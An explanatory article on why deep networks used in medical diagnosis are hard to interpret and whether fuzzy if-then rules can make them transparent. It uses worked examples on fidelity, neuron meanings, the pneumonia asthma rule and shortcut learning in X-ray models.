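# Deep networks in medical diagnosis: why they are hard to explain and whether fuzzy rules can make them transparent

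## What are a deep network, a fuzzy set and a fuzzy rule?

A deep network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a row of laboratory results, into an output, such as a diagnosis, by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. A training procedure sets its diagnostic criteria by adjusting thousands or millions of weights on past cases. People call such a model a black box because someone who can look up every weight may still not know why the network diagnosed pneumonia in one patient and not in the next. A fuzzy rule is much easier to read. A doctor can check or dispute a rule such as "If temperature is high and oxygen saturation is low, then pneumonia is likely." Its conditions can be partly true, so a borderline fever still affects the conclusion. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to combine the accuracy of networks with the readability of rules.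 Some derive rules from a network after training, while others train a network whose parts are fuzzy rules, as in the ANFIS architecture.

### Units, layers and training

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function f to the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

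*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates this with a simple activation, the step function. The unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds −b, and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with body temperature as its only input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −38.5 acts as a fever alarm, because it outputs 1 only when the temperature is above 38.5 °C.

Modern networks mostly use gentler activations. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) takes as its example, returns max(0, z), so a positive total stays unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Without a nonlinear activation like these, a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum, and the network could represent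 only straight-line relations between symptoms and diagnosis.

A layer is a row of units that share the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the input layer has one unit for each feature of the patient and the output layer has one for each possible diagnosis. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Even a single layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each has 10,000 weights. Networks for images are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, but their units do the same arithmetic as those in other networks.

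Training sets the network's weights. The designers feed in cases with known answers and use a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from those answers. *xDNN(ASP)* uses a simple one, half the sum of squared errors, E = ½ Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where yᵢ is the right answer for case i and ŷᵢ is the network's output. If 1 stands for pneumonia and the network gives 0.7 for a patient who has it, that patient adds ½ × 0.3² = 0.045 to the loss. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. This loss depends only on the outputs, so nothing in training pushes the numbers inside the hidden layers towards quantities that a doctor would have a name for.

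### Fuzzy sets and the words attached to them

In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) started from the observation that most everyday classes have no exact criteria of membership. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but he wrote that starfish and bacteria have an ambiguous status. A fuzzy set gives each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1, assigned by a membership function. An ordinary set is the special case in which the only grades are 0 and 1. For the numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a grade of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a characterisation precise but subjective, which is fair because somebody has to choose the membership function, even though the grades it gives are exact.

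In a clinical example with invented numbers, the membership of a temperature T in "high temperature" is 0 up to 37.5 °C, (T − 37.5)/2 between 37.5 °C and 39.5 °C, and 1 from 39.5 °C. Saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The membership of a saturation S in "low saturation" is 1 up to 88%, (96 − S)/8 between 88% and 96%, and 0 from 96%. A patient at 38.5 °C and 90% then has a high temperature to degree 0.5 and a low saturation to degree 0.75.

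Membership functions can also have other shapes, such as triangles, trapezoids and bell curves. For one-sided notions such as "greater than", Simiński and Wnuk (2024), in *Automatic Extraction of Linguistic Description from Fuzzy Rule Base*, list a sigmoidal function, 1/(1 + exp(−s(x − c))), where c is the point of half membership and s sets the steepness. A logistic unit with one input, weight s and bias −sc has the same formula, so a single unit of a network can compute a membership degree. This resemblance is less helpful for a unit with forty inputs, because no obvious word describes a weighted sum of forty measurements.

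The word that names a fuzzy set is its linguistic label. *Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, a set of lecture notes from Delft University of Technology, gives the variable "temperature" the labels "low", "medium" and "high", each with its own fuzzy set. To keep the labels meaningful, the notes recommend using few sets, nine at most, with a single peak each and not too much overlap. Designers often want the sets to form a fuzzy partition, in which the memberships add up to 1 at every value. If membership in "normal temperature" is 1 minus membership in "high temperature", the two sets form a partition, and 38.5 °C is half normal and half high.

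A fuzzy label has no universal meaning. The Delft notes give the example of a gas burner, where the numbers behind "low" and "high" oxygen flow are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the burner and the fuel. A geriatrician might likewise want "high temperature" to begin lower than a paediatrician would. Software can make this dependence harder to see. Simiński and Wnuk wrote a program that names fuzzy sets automatically, on a scale from "micro" to "giant". For a bell-shaped set, it picks the word by comparing the set's centre with the average and standard deviation of the data, so the same curve could get a different word in a hospital with sicker patients.

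### When a rule fires

The two conditions between "if" and "then" in the pneumonia rule form its antecedent. The rule's firing strength, which the Delft notes call the degree of fulfilment, is the degree to which a patient satisfies the antecedent as a whole. Its value depends on how "and" is defined. Zadeh used the minimum of the degrees to which the patient satisfies each condition, and a common alternative is their product. For the patient at 38.5 °C and 90%, the firing strength is 0.5 with the minimum and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 with the product.

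With the minimum, only the weakest condition counts, so this patient's saturation could fall from 90% to 80% and the rule would still fire at 0.5. With the product, every partly met condition lowers the result, so a rule with ten conditions, each satisfied to degree 0.9, fires at only 0.35.

A crisp rule has thresholds instead of slopes. The table compares the fuzzy rule with a crisp rule that applies at 38.5 °C or above and at 90% or below.

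| Temperature | Saturation | "High temperature" | "Low saturation" | Fires at (product) | Fires at (minimum) | Crisp rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.5 °C | 90% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | applies |
| 38.4 °C | 90% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.45 | does not apply |
| 39.5 °C | 91% | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | does not apply |
| 37.4 °C | 85% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | does not apply |

A tenth of a degree switches the crisp rule off but barely changes how strongly the fuzzy rule fires. The patient with 39.5 °C and 91% has a higher fever than the first but misses the crisp rule by one percentage point of saturation. The fuzzy rule fires more strongly for this patient than for the first. It still relies on arbitrary numbers, though, because a person or an algorithm has to set its four end points, compared with two thresholds for the crisp rule.

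These degrees are not probabilities. The 0.5 describes how well the word "high" fits a reading of 38.5 °C, not any doubt about the reading itself. Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature", and the arithmetic is also different. The probability that a patient both has and does not have pneumonia is 0, but the degree to which 38.5 °C is both high and not high is 0.5, taking the minimum for "and". Likewise, a rule that fires at 0.375 does not mean that the patient has a 37.5% chance of pneumonia. To estimate that chance, someone would have to count how many patients with that firing strength had the disease.

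Some systems also give each rule a weight, a number that scales its firing strength according to how much the rule should be trusted. A weight of 0.8 reduces the firing strength of 0.375 to 0.3. In a variant described in the Delft notes, one antecedent can have several conclusions, each with its own factor, such as "slow" with 0.9 and "moderate" with 0.2. This makes the rules easier to fit to data but, according to the notes, harder to read, because such a rule no longer has a single conclusion.

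### Labels or numbers as conclusions

The effect of a rule that fires depends on the form of its conclusion. In the older form, called a Mamdani rule, the conclusion is a label. The name comes from *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (first published in 1975), in which Mamdani and Assilian (1999) turned a human operator's stated rules of thumb into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. They had set out to study how people might interact with a learning controller, but the operator's rules worked "far better than expected" without any learning.

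A Mamdani rule for the patient might end in "then risk is high". Add a second rule, "if temperature is not high and saturation is not low, then risk is low", and measure risk on an invented scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Let "high risk" contain 75 to degree 0.5 and 100 to degree 1, and let "low risk" contain 25 to degree 0.5 and 0 to degree 1. By minimum, the first rule fires at 0.5 and the second at min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25. Mamdani's method caps each conclusion at the firing strength of its rule, so that 75 and 100 both end up with 0.5, and 0 and 25 both with 0.25. The result is still a fuzzy set. To get a single number out of it, a step that engineers call defuzzification, one usually takes the centre of gravity:

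(0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 100) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 62.5

Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, kept the fuzzy antecedent and put a formula in the conclusion. They tried the method on a water-cleaning process and a steelworks converter. Such rules are now called Takagi-Sugeno-Kang rules, with Kang added for a later collaborator of Sugeno's. In the simplest case the formula is just a number. Suppose the first rule's conclusion is a risk of 90 and the second's is a risk of 10. Using the product, the rules fire at 0.375 and 0.125, and the output is the average of the two conclusions, weighted by firing strength: (0.375 × 90 + 0.125 × 10) / 0.5 = 70. The first rule could instead use the formula 60 + 5 × (96 − saturation), which gives 90 for this patient and 80 for one with a saturation of 92%.

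Numbers are easier to learn from data than labels, because standard least-squares methods can estimate them, but they are further from ordinary speech. Simiński and Wnuk describe Mamdani systems as less precise but more interpretable, which matches the usual experience. A doctor can dispute "risk is high", but it is less clear how they would dispute a coefficient of 5.

The two rules in the example also don't cover every case. For the patient at 37.4 °C and 85%, neither rule fires, the weighted average divides by zero, and a person who is dangerously short of oxygen gets no output. To cover every case with rules of this style, the designer needs one for every combination of labels. Two inputs with two labels each need four rules, and three inputs with five labels each need 125, a case that the Delft notes work through. Ten inputs with three labels each would need 59,049. Each rule would be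 readable, but there would be too many for anyone to read them all. Control engineers mostly avoid this problem because, according to IEEE's *Takagi-Sugeno model*, practical systems of that type typically have between two and ten rules. It is harder to avoid in diagnosis, where there are dozens of possible findings.

### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true of the network

By 1980 Zadeh was listing medical diagnosis among the applications of fuzzy sets, and by 1990 researchers were extracting fuzzy rules from diagnostic networks instead of asking experts for them. In *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules* (1990), Hayashi trained a small network with one hidden layer to distinguish four disorders of the liver and bile ducts using the patient's sex and nine biochemical tests. The network correctly diagnosed 75.5% of 163 patients not used in training,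 against 65.0% for linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method. Hayashi then extracted 48 rules from the network, 12 for confirming a disease and 36 for excluding one, and gave each a verbal grade of certainty such as "Very True".

The whole set of rules like these is a global explanation of how the model behaves in general, while the rule that fires for a particular patient is a local explanation of one output for one input. A good local explanation may not apply to the next patient. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between local and global explanations in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*.

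Either kind can be wrong about the network. Fidelity is the share of tested cases on which a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network, gives the same output as the network. If the rules match the network on 950 of 1,000 patients, their fidelity is 95%, however many of those shared answers are correct. Accuracy is agreement with the true diagnosis. Hayashi reported an accuracy of 87.7% for twelve of the extracted rules, which indicates how useful they were as a diagnostic aid but very little about the network they came from. Correcting some of the network's mistakes raises the rules' accuracy but lowers their fidelity.

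An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it names the factors and steps that the network actually uses, which is a stronger requirement than fidelity. Suppose that a network detects pneumonia from saturation and heart rate and gives temperature no weight. Fever raises heart rate, so in most patients the two rise together, and the rule about temperature and saturation could agree with the network nearly every time. The rule would then have high fidelity but still be wrong about what the network uses. The error would show up in a patient with a fever who takes beta blockers, which slow the heart. The rule would indicate pneumonia because of the fever, while the network would give a different answer because it depends on heart rate.

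Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have run into the same problem. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates "behavioural" faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from "explanatory" faithfulness, where the steps match as well. Behavioural faithfulness does not establish explanatory faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses readable replacement models, which researchers build to imitate a network and then study in its place. It points out that if two mechanisms give the same output in every test, a test of outputs has to rate them as equally faithful, even where the readable parts correspond to nothing in the original. The outputs do not always match, either. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) put formal bounds on how far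 such replacements depart from the original and found a substantial gap in every layer, although penalising the gap during training cut it by about 90%.

The faithfulness of fuzzy rules depends largely on whether they are the model or only describe one. Rizzo and colleagues do not doubt the faithfulness of fuzzy rule-based models, apart from a caveat about rescaled inputs, and that is reasonable as long as the rules themselves compute the output. Rules that imitate a network are not guaranteed to be faithful. They may well be what Rizzo and colleagues call plausible, meaning that they fit the user's own idea of how the model works, but an explanation that is plausible and unfaithful can deceive, as they warn. The temperature rule for the heart-rate network is unfaithful but plausible, since a doctor would expect fever with low oxygen in pneumonia.

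## Why is it hard to say how a deep network reaches its answer?

It is hard to check a rule against a network because the weights don't show the network's reasons. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it behaves as it does.

A single unit such as the fever alarm is fully explained by its weight of 1 and bias of −38.5. In a network with several hidden units, even the list of weights is partly arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, changes the list but not the outputs. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out of it also leaves the outputs unchanged. A large weight inside a network therefore doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output.

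### Inputs and features without names

The fever alarm is also easy to read because a temperature means something by itself, whereas a single pixel doesn't. An X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives the network more than a million inputs, and if the patient stands slightly further to the left, most of them show a different bit of tissue. A pixel's shade also depends on how the scan was converted to a picture. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) converted CT scans using 38 brightness settings, depending on the type of scan, so the same grey can stand for one density of tissue in the chest and another in the abdomen.

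A radiologist reaches a diagnosis through findings that have names, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. A network uses hidden units, and because its training rewards only correct outputs, a unit can come to represent any quantity that helps. That might be the edge of a rib, or a mixture of texture and position for which no word exists. To work out what a unit represents, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most and guess what they have in common. The guess can easily be wrong. If all the images show fluid around the lung, and all come from patients who were too ill to stand for the X-ray, the unit may respond to the fluid or to the way a chest looks when the patient is lying down.

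### A different formula for different patients

Laboratory results and vital signs do have names, but the effect of one of them usually depends on the others. A small network with invented numbers is enough to see this. Let f be the patient's fever in degrees above 37 °C, and d the oxygen deficit in percentage points of saturation below 96%. Three ReLU units take these two inputs:

h₁ = max(0, f − 1)

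h₂ = max(0, d − 4)

h₃ = max(0, 2f + d − 8)

The output is a risk score, 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of three units. Each unit is on for patients on one side of a straight line and off, with an output of 0, for those on the other. The first is on when temperature is above 38 °C, the second when oxygen saturation is below 92%, and the third when fever and oxygen deficit together are severe enough. The three lines divide the plane of possible temperature and oxygen readings into seven regions. Within each region, the same units are on for every patient, so one linear formula gives the score.

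| Units on | Example patient | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.5 °C, 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.5 °C, 94% | 2f − 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 37.5 °C, 90% | d − 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 38.2 °C, 91% | 2f + d − 6 | 1.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 40 °C, 93% | 4f + d − 10 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 37.5 °C, 86% | 2f + 2d − 12 | 9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 39 °C, 90% | 4f + 2d − 14 | 6 |

An eighth region, with only the third unit on, is impossible, because 2f + d is at most 6 when the other two units are off. The effect of fever on the network's score depends on the patient. For the first patient, a slight rise in temperature adds nothing to the score. For the second it adds 2 points per degree, and for the patient at 40 °C it adds 4. Each row amounts to an if-then rule, which is why a network could conceivably be translated exactly into rules.

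Seven rows are easy to read, but the number grows quickly. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum for one layer of n ReLU units with k inputs, using a theorem from geometry:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. For three units and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, with one region for the uncut plane, one for each line, and one for each point where two lines cross. A layer of 100 units can make 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten.

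Extra layers can raise the maximum much further, because a layer can fold the input space before the next one cuts it. For example, two units can compute how far a temperature T is from 37 °C, as max(0, T − 37) + max(0, 37 − T). Both 35.5 °C and 38.5 °C then become 1.5, as if someone had folded the temperature scale at 37. A unit in the next layer that comes on at 1.5 now has two switching points on the original scale, although it makes only one cut. A later layer can fold the result again. For L layers of n units each, with n at least as large as k, Montúfar and colleagues proved that the maximum is at least

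⌊n/k⌋^(k(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)]

where ⌊n/k⌋ is n/k rounded down. With two inputs, two layers of four units can make at least 44 regions, while a single layer of eight can make at most 37. With 16 units the gap is much wider: at least 704 regions for four layers of four, and at most 137 for a single layer.

Only carefully chosen weights reach these maxima, though. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of regions does not grow exponentially with depth, under certain conditions on the weights. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the on-off patterns in two-dimensional slices of the input space. A network with N units had about N²/2 patterns in a slice, or 1,800 for 60 units, and training barely changed this. The count can also overstate how many different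 things a network does, because neighbouring regions may have nearly the same formula. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many did.

The argument that networks are opaque therefore shouldn't rest on the trillions of regions. But Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of regions still has the number of inputs as its exponent, so a typical network that takes ten or twenty laboratory values is likely to have far more regions than anyone could read. Networks with smooth activations, such as the logistic function, have no sharp regions, but the effect of an extra degree of fever still varies from patient to patient.

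### Does a neuron have one meaning?

If there are too many formulas to read, one could instead try to work out what each unit represents. This is difficult when information about a single finding is spread over several units. Suppose that a measures fluid in the lungs and b measures the size of the heart, and that one unit outputs a + b and another outputs a − b. Both units respond to both findings, so neither has an obvious meaning. The two outputs still contain both measurements, because half their sum is a and half their difference is b.

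A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The two units above are an example, since they represent only two features between them.

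Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons were typically mixed. Anthropic (2023) concluded from work on a small language model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers then try to interpret those features instead of the neurons.

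In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped find one of the original examples of superposition in an image classifier called InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

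The 90% figure is much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable. But the 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as a single meaning. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata sees these as natural offshoots of one meaning, but a stricter judge might count several.

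Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it fire, and they tested their findings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two things with little in common, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were indeed spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but the neurons involved mostly stood for related concepts.

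*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, gives more detail on a different Qwen model. This model sends each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, so a rather vague description could pass. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

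Even if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, there may be too many neurons for their meanings to explain an answer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post of November 2026, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai measured how many neurons per token 23 language models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of 286,000 meanings for one token would be too long to be useful, even if it were accurate. Explanations of a single task can be much shorter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that such explanations can be as small when built from neurons as when built from the features of sparse autoencoders. Still, nobody has explained a whole large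 model in this way, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from that goal towards work with more immediate uses in AI safety.

These results are encouraging for medicine, but indirect. They make it hard to argue that networks must mix unrelated concepts. But words already have meanings, and anyone can check whether a neuron responds to the Titanic, while checking a description of a shadow on a lung takes a radiologist. The result for the image classifier is closer to diagnosis, but it depended on a modified architecture, which a hospital's network may not have. A neuron with a single clear meaning could also stand for something medically irrelevant, such as the make of the scanner.

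### Readable features in medical images

Some researchers have looked inside medical imaging models directly, so far mostly with sparse autoencoders. Wesp and colleagues applied them to BiomedParse, which specialises in biomedical images, and the general-purpose image model DINOv3, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They measured performance on anatomical classification by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With just ten features, BiomedParse had an AUC of about 0.80, or 87.8% of its original 0.907. The percentage makes the result look slightly better than it is, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the original.

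To test whether the features had meanings, Wesp and colleagues took the 100 most coherent features from each model and had an AI model describe each one from the images that activated it. A second run of the same AI model was given the images and five possible descriptions. It ranked the correct description first for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The descriptions covered properties such as the type of scan, the body part and the patient's age or sex. No clinician checked the descriptions, and none could cover disease because the dataset excludes pathological cases. The study shows that readable features can form without being specified in advance, but a diagnostic model needs features that represent disease.

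*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) came closer to that with Mammo-CLIP, a model for mammograms. The paper's sparse autoencoder produced 16,384 features, identified by number, and keeping only about ten of them was often enough to nearly restore the model's performance. For suspicious calcifications, small deposits that can indicate cancer, seven of the top ten features were strongly active inside the area marked in the dataset's annotations. But the match was rough, and none of these features scored above 0.28 on a stricter measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

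Another feature, number 15699, responded to an irrelevant part of the background in images with and without calcifications, and it still did so after further training had improved the model. Nakka took this as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding features. That may be right, but a feature that is active in both kinds of image does little to distinguish them, and because Nakka switched features off in groups, the effect of this one is uncertain. The accuracy figures did not reveal the feature. With the autoencoder in place, the improved model had an AUC of 0.979 for calcifications.

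### Equally accurate for different reasons

A high score doesn't show which reasons produced it, because several sets of reasons can produce the same score. Suppose that in the training data, heart rate always rises by exactly 10 beats per minute for each degree of fever. Let f again be the fever in degrees and h the rise in heart rate. One network computes a risk of 2f, a second computes 0.2h and a third f + 0.1h. All three give a risk of 4 to a patient with 2 degrees of fever and 20 extra beats per minute. They also agree on every patient in the training data, so their losses are identical, and the starting weights determine which of the three training produces.

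The networks give different answers only when a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern, like the one on beta blockers. Someone who is dehydrated, with 30 extra beats and no fever, gets 0 from the first network, 6 from the second and 3 from the third. If the test data come from the same hospital as the training data, such patients may be too rare to affect the result, and testing can then miss that a network relies on a dangerous reason.

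The two models that Wesp and colleagues compared also had almost the same AUC, 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3, but their internal features differed. The researchers scored how consistently a feature's top images showed the same few organs. Across 32 settings of the autoencoder, DINOv3 scored between 0.36 and 0.71, and BiomedParse, despite its medical training, between 0.04 and 0.39. When the researchers searched for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient, DINOv3's features returned abdomens, while BiomedParse's returned chests. This was a single query, and the models differ in design as well as training, so it doesn't prove that they classify organs for different reasons. But the differences make it risky to assume that an explanation of one model holds for another with the same accuracy, or for a network that a hospital has retrained.

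## Does a diagnostic model need to be explainable?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States had a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia well, but they did not know why it rated one patient as safer than another. They wanted a model to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models used up to 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and a history of asthma.

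The network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Another of the eight methods, a rule learner, produced crisp if-then rules, for example that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 will die. The methods performed similarly in the tests. Among patients predicted to survive, the share who died differed by no more than about one percentage point between models.

### The asthma rule

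The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who had worked on the networks, recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that he asked the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 1997 paper does not mention the rule, so the story comes from Caruana's later accounts.

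More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and that 20% would die at home. Both the training set and the test set contain only patients who got intensive care, so a model that predicts 5% looks accurate. If a hospital then sent these patients home because their predicted risk was low, 20% of them would die. The mistake depends on an assumption that Cooper and colleagues had stated openly. Since all their patients had been in hospital, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death there would also have a very low risk at home.

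The rule revealed the fault because it put one finding and one conclusion into a sentence that contradicted what doctors knew. In the network, the same finding passed through eight hidden units, and its effect could vary with the patient's other results. Someone who already suspected that the network handled asthma wrongly could have changed that input from "no" to "yes" and seen the predicted risk fall, without understanding the weights, but nobody would have thought to try this without the rule. Caruana, Lou and colleagues treated it as certain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the network had learned the pattern too, although they reported no test of this.

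The team knew several ways to repair how the network handled asthma, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they dropped the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, for instance, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, a model that gives each finding a single weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

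Readable rules still leave a lot of reading to do. The final rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules, and the rule learner could miss a pattern altogether. Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious patterns when they returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each finding:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

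Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of findings. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of death to the chance of survival. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single findings and ten for pairs. A temperature above 41.5 °C added one or more to the log-odds, and an increase of one raises a 10% risk of death to about 23%. A finding that belongs to none of the ten pairs adds the same amount for every patient with the same value, which is not the case in a ReLU network.

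The curves showed that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and intensive care explained all three. The heart-rate curve led them to discover that the database recorded a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, because it used 0 for both normal and missing values. An expert can flatten or redraw a misleading curve. Caruana advised against deleting asthma from the data, presumably because the same pattern could remain, less visibly, in related findings such as wheezing.

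Whether a model is wrong to count asthma as lowering the risk of death depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should count it that way, as Caruana pointed out, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not.

Choosing the safer model in this case sacrificed little accuracy, although people often cite it as an example of trading accuracy for safety. On the 14,199 patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, the network was about 0.02 better, and the model with curves reached 0.857. The widely quoted gap of 0.86 to 0.77 matches results from a second dataset. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686 to predict death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. Their best network scored 0.863 and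 logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on only 800 patients, so its variable selection probably went wrong. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The asthma pattern reflected something that happened to patients, but an imaging network can rely on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their colleagues at the University of Washington examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained several networks using the approach of published papers, then tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from elsewhere. The networks did well on images from the same dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on those from elsewhere (Allen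 School, 2021).

In the worst case, all the positive X-rays come from one source and all the negative ones from another. A network can then score perfectly by recognising the source. To find out what these networks relied on, the researchers used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, and altered images made by a second kind of network. The important features included text markers at the edge of the X-ray and the position of the patient. Janizek warned that such a system can seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problem becomes clear only across many.

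An earlier study of ordinary pneumonia shows how much a shortcut can inflate a score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

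Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. This is because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In a random pair of one positive and one negative X-ray, the chance that ranking by hospital gives the right order is therefore 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and each tie counts as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

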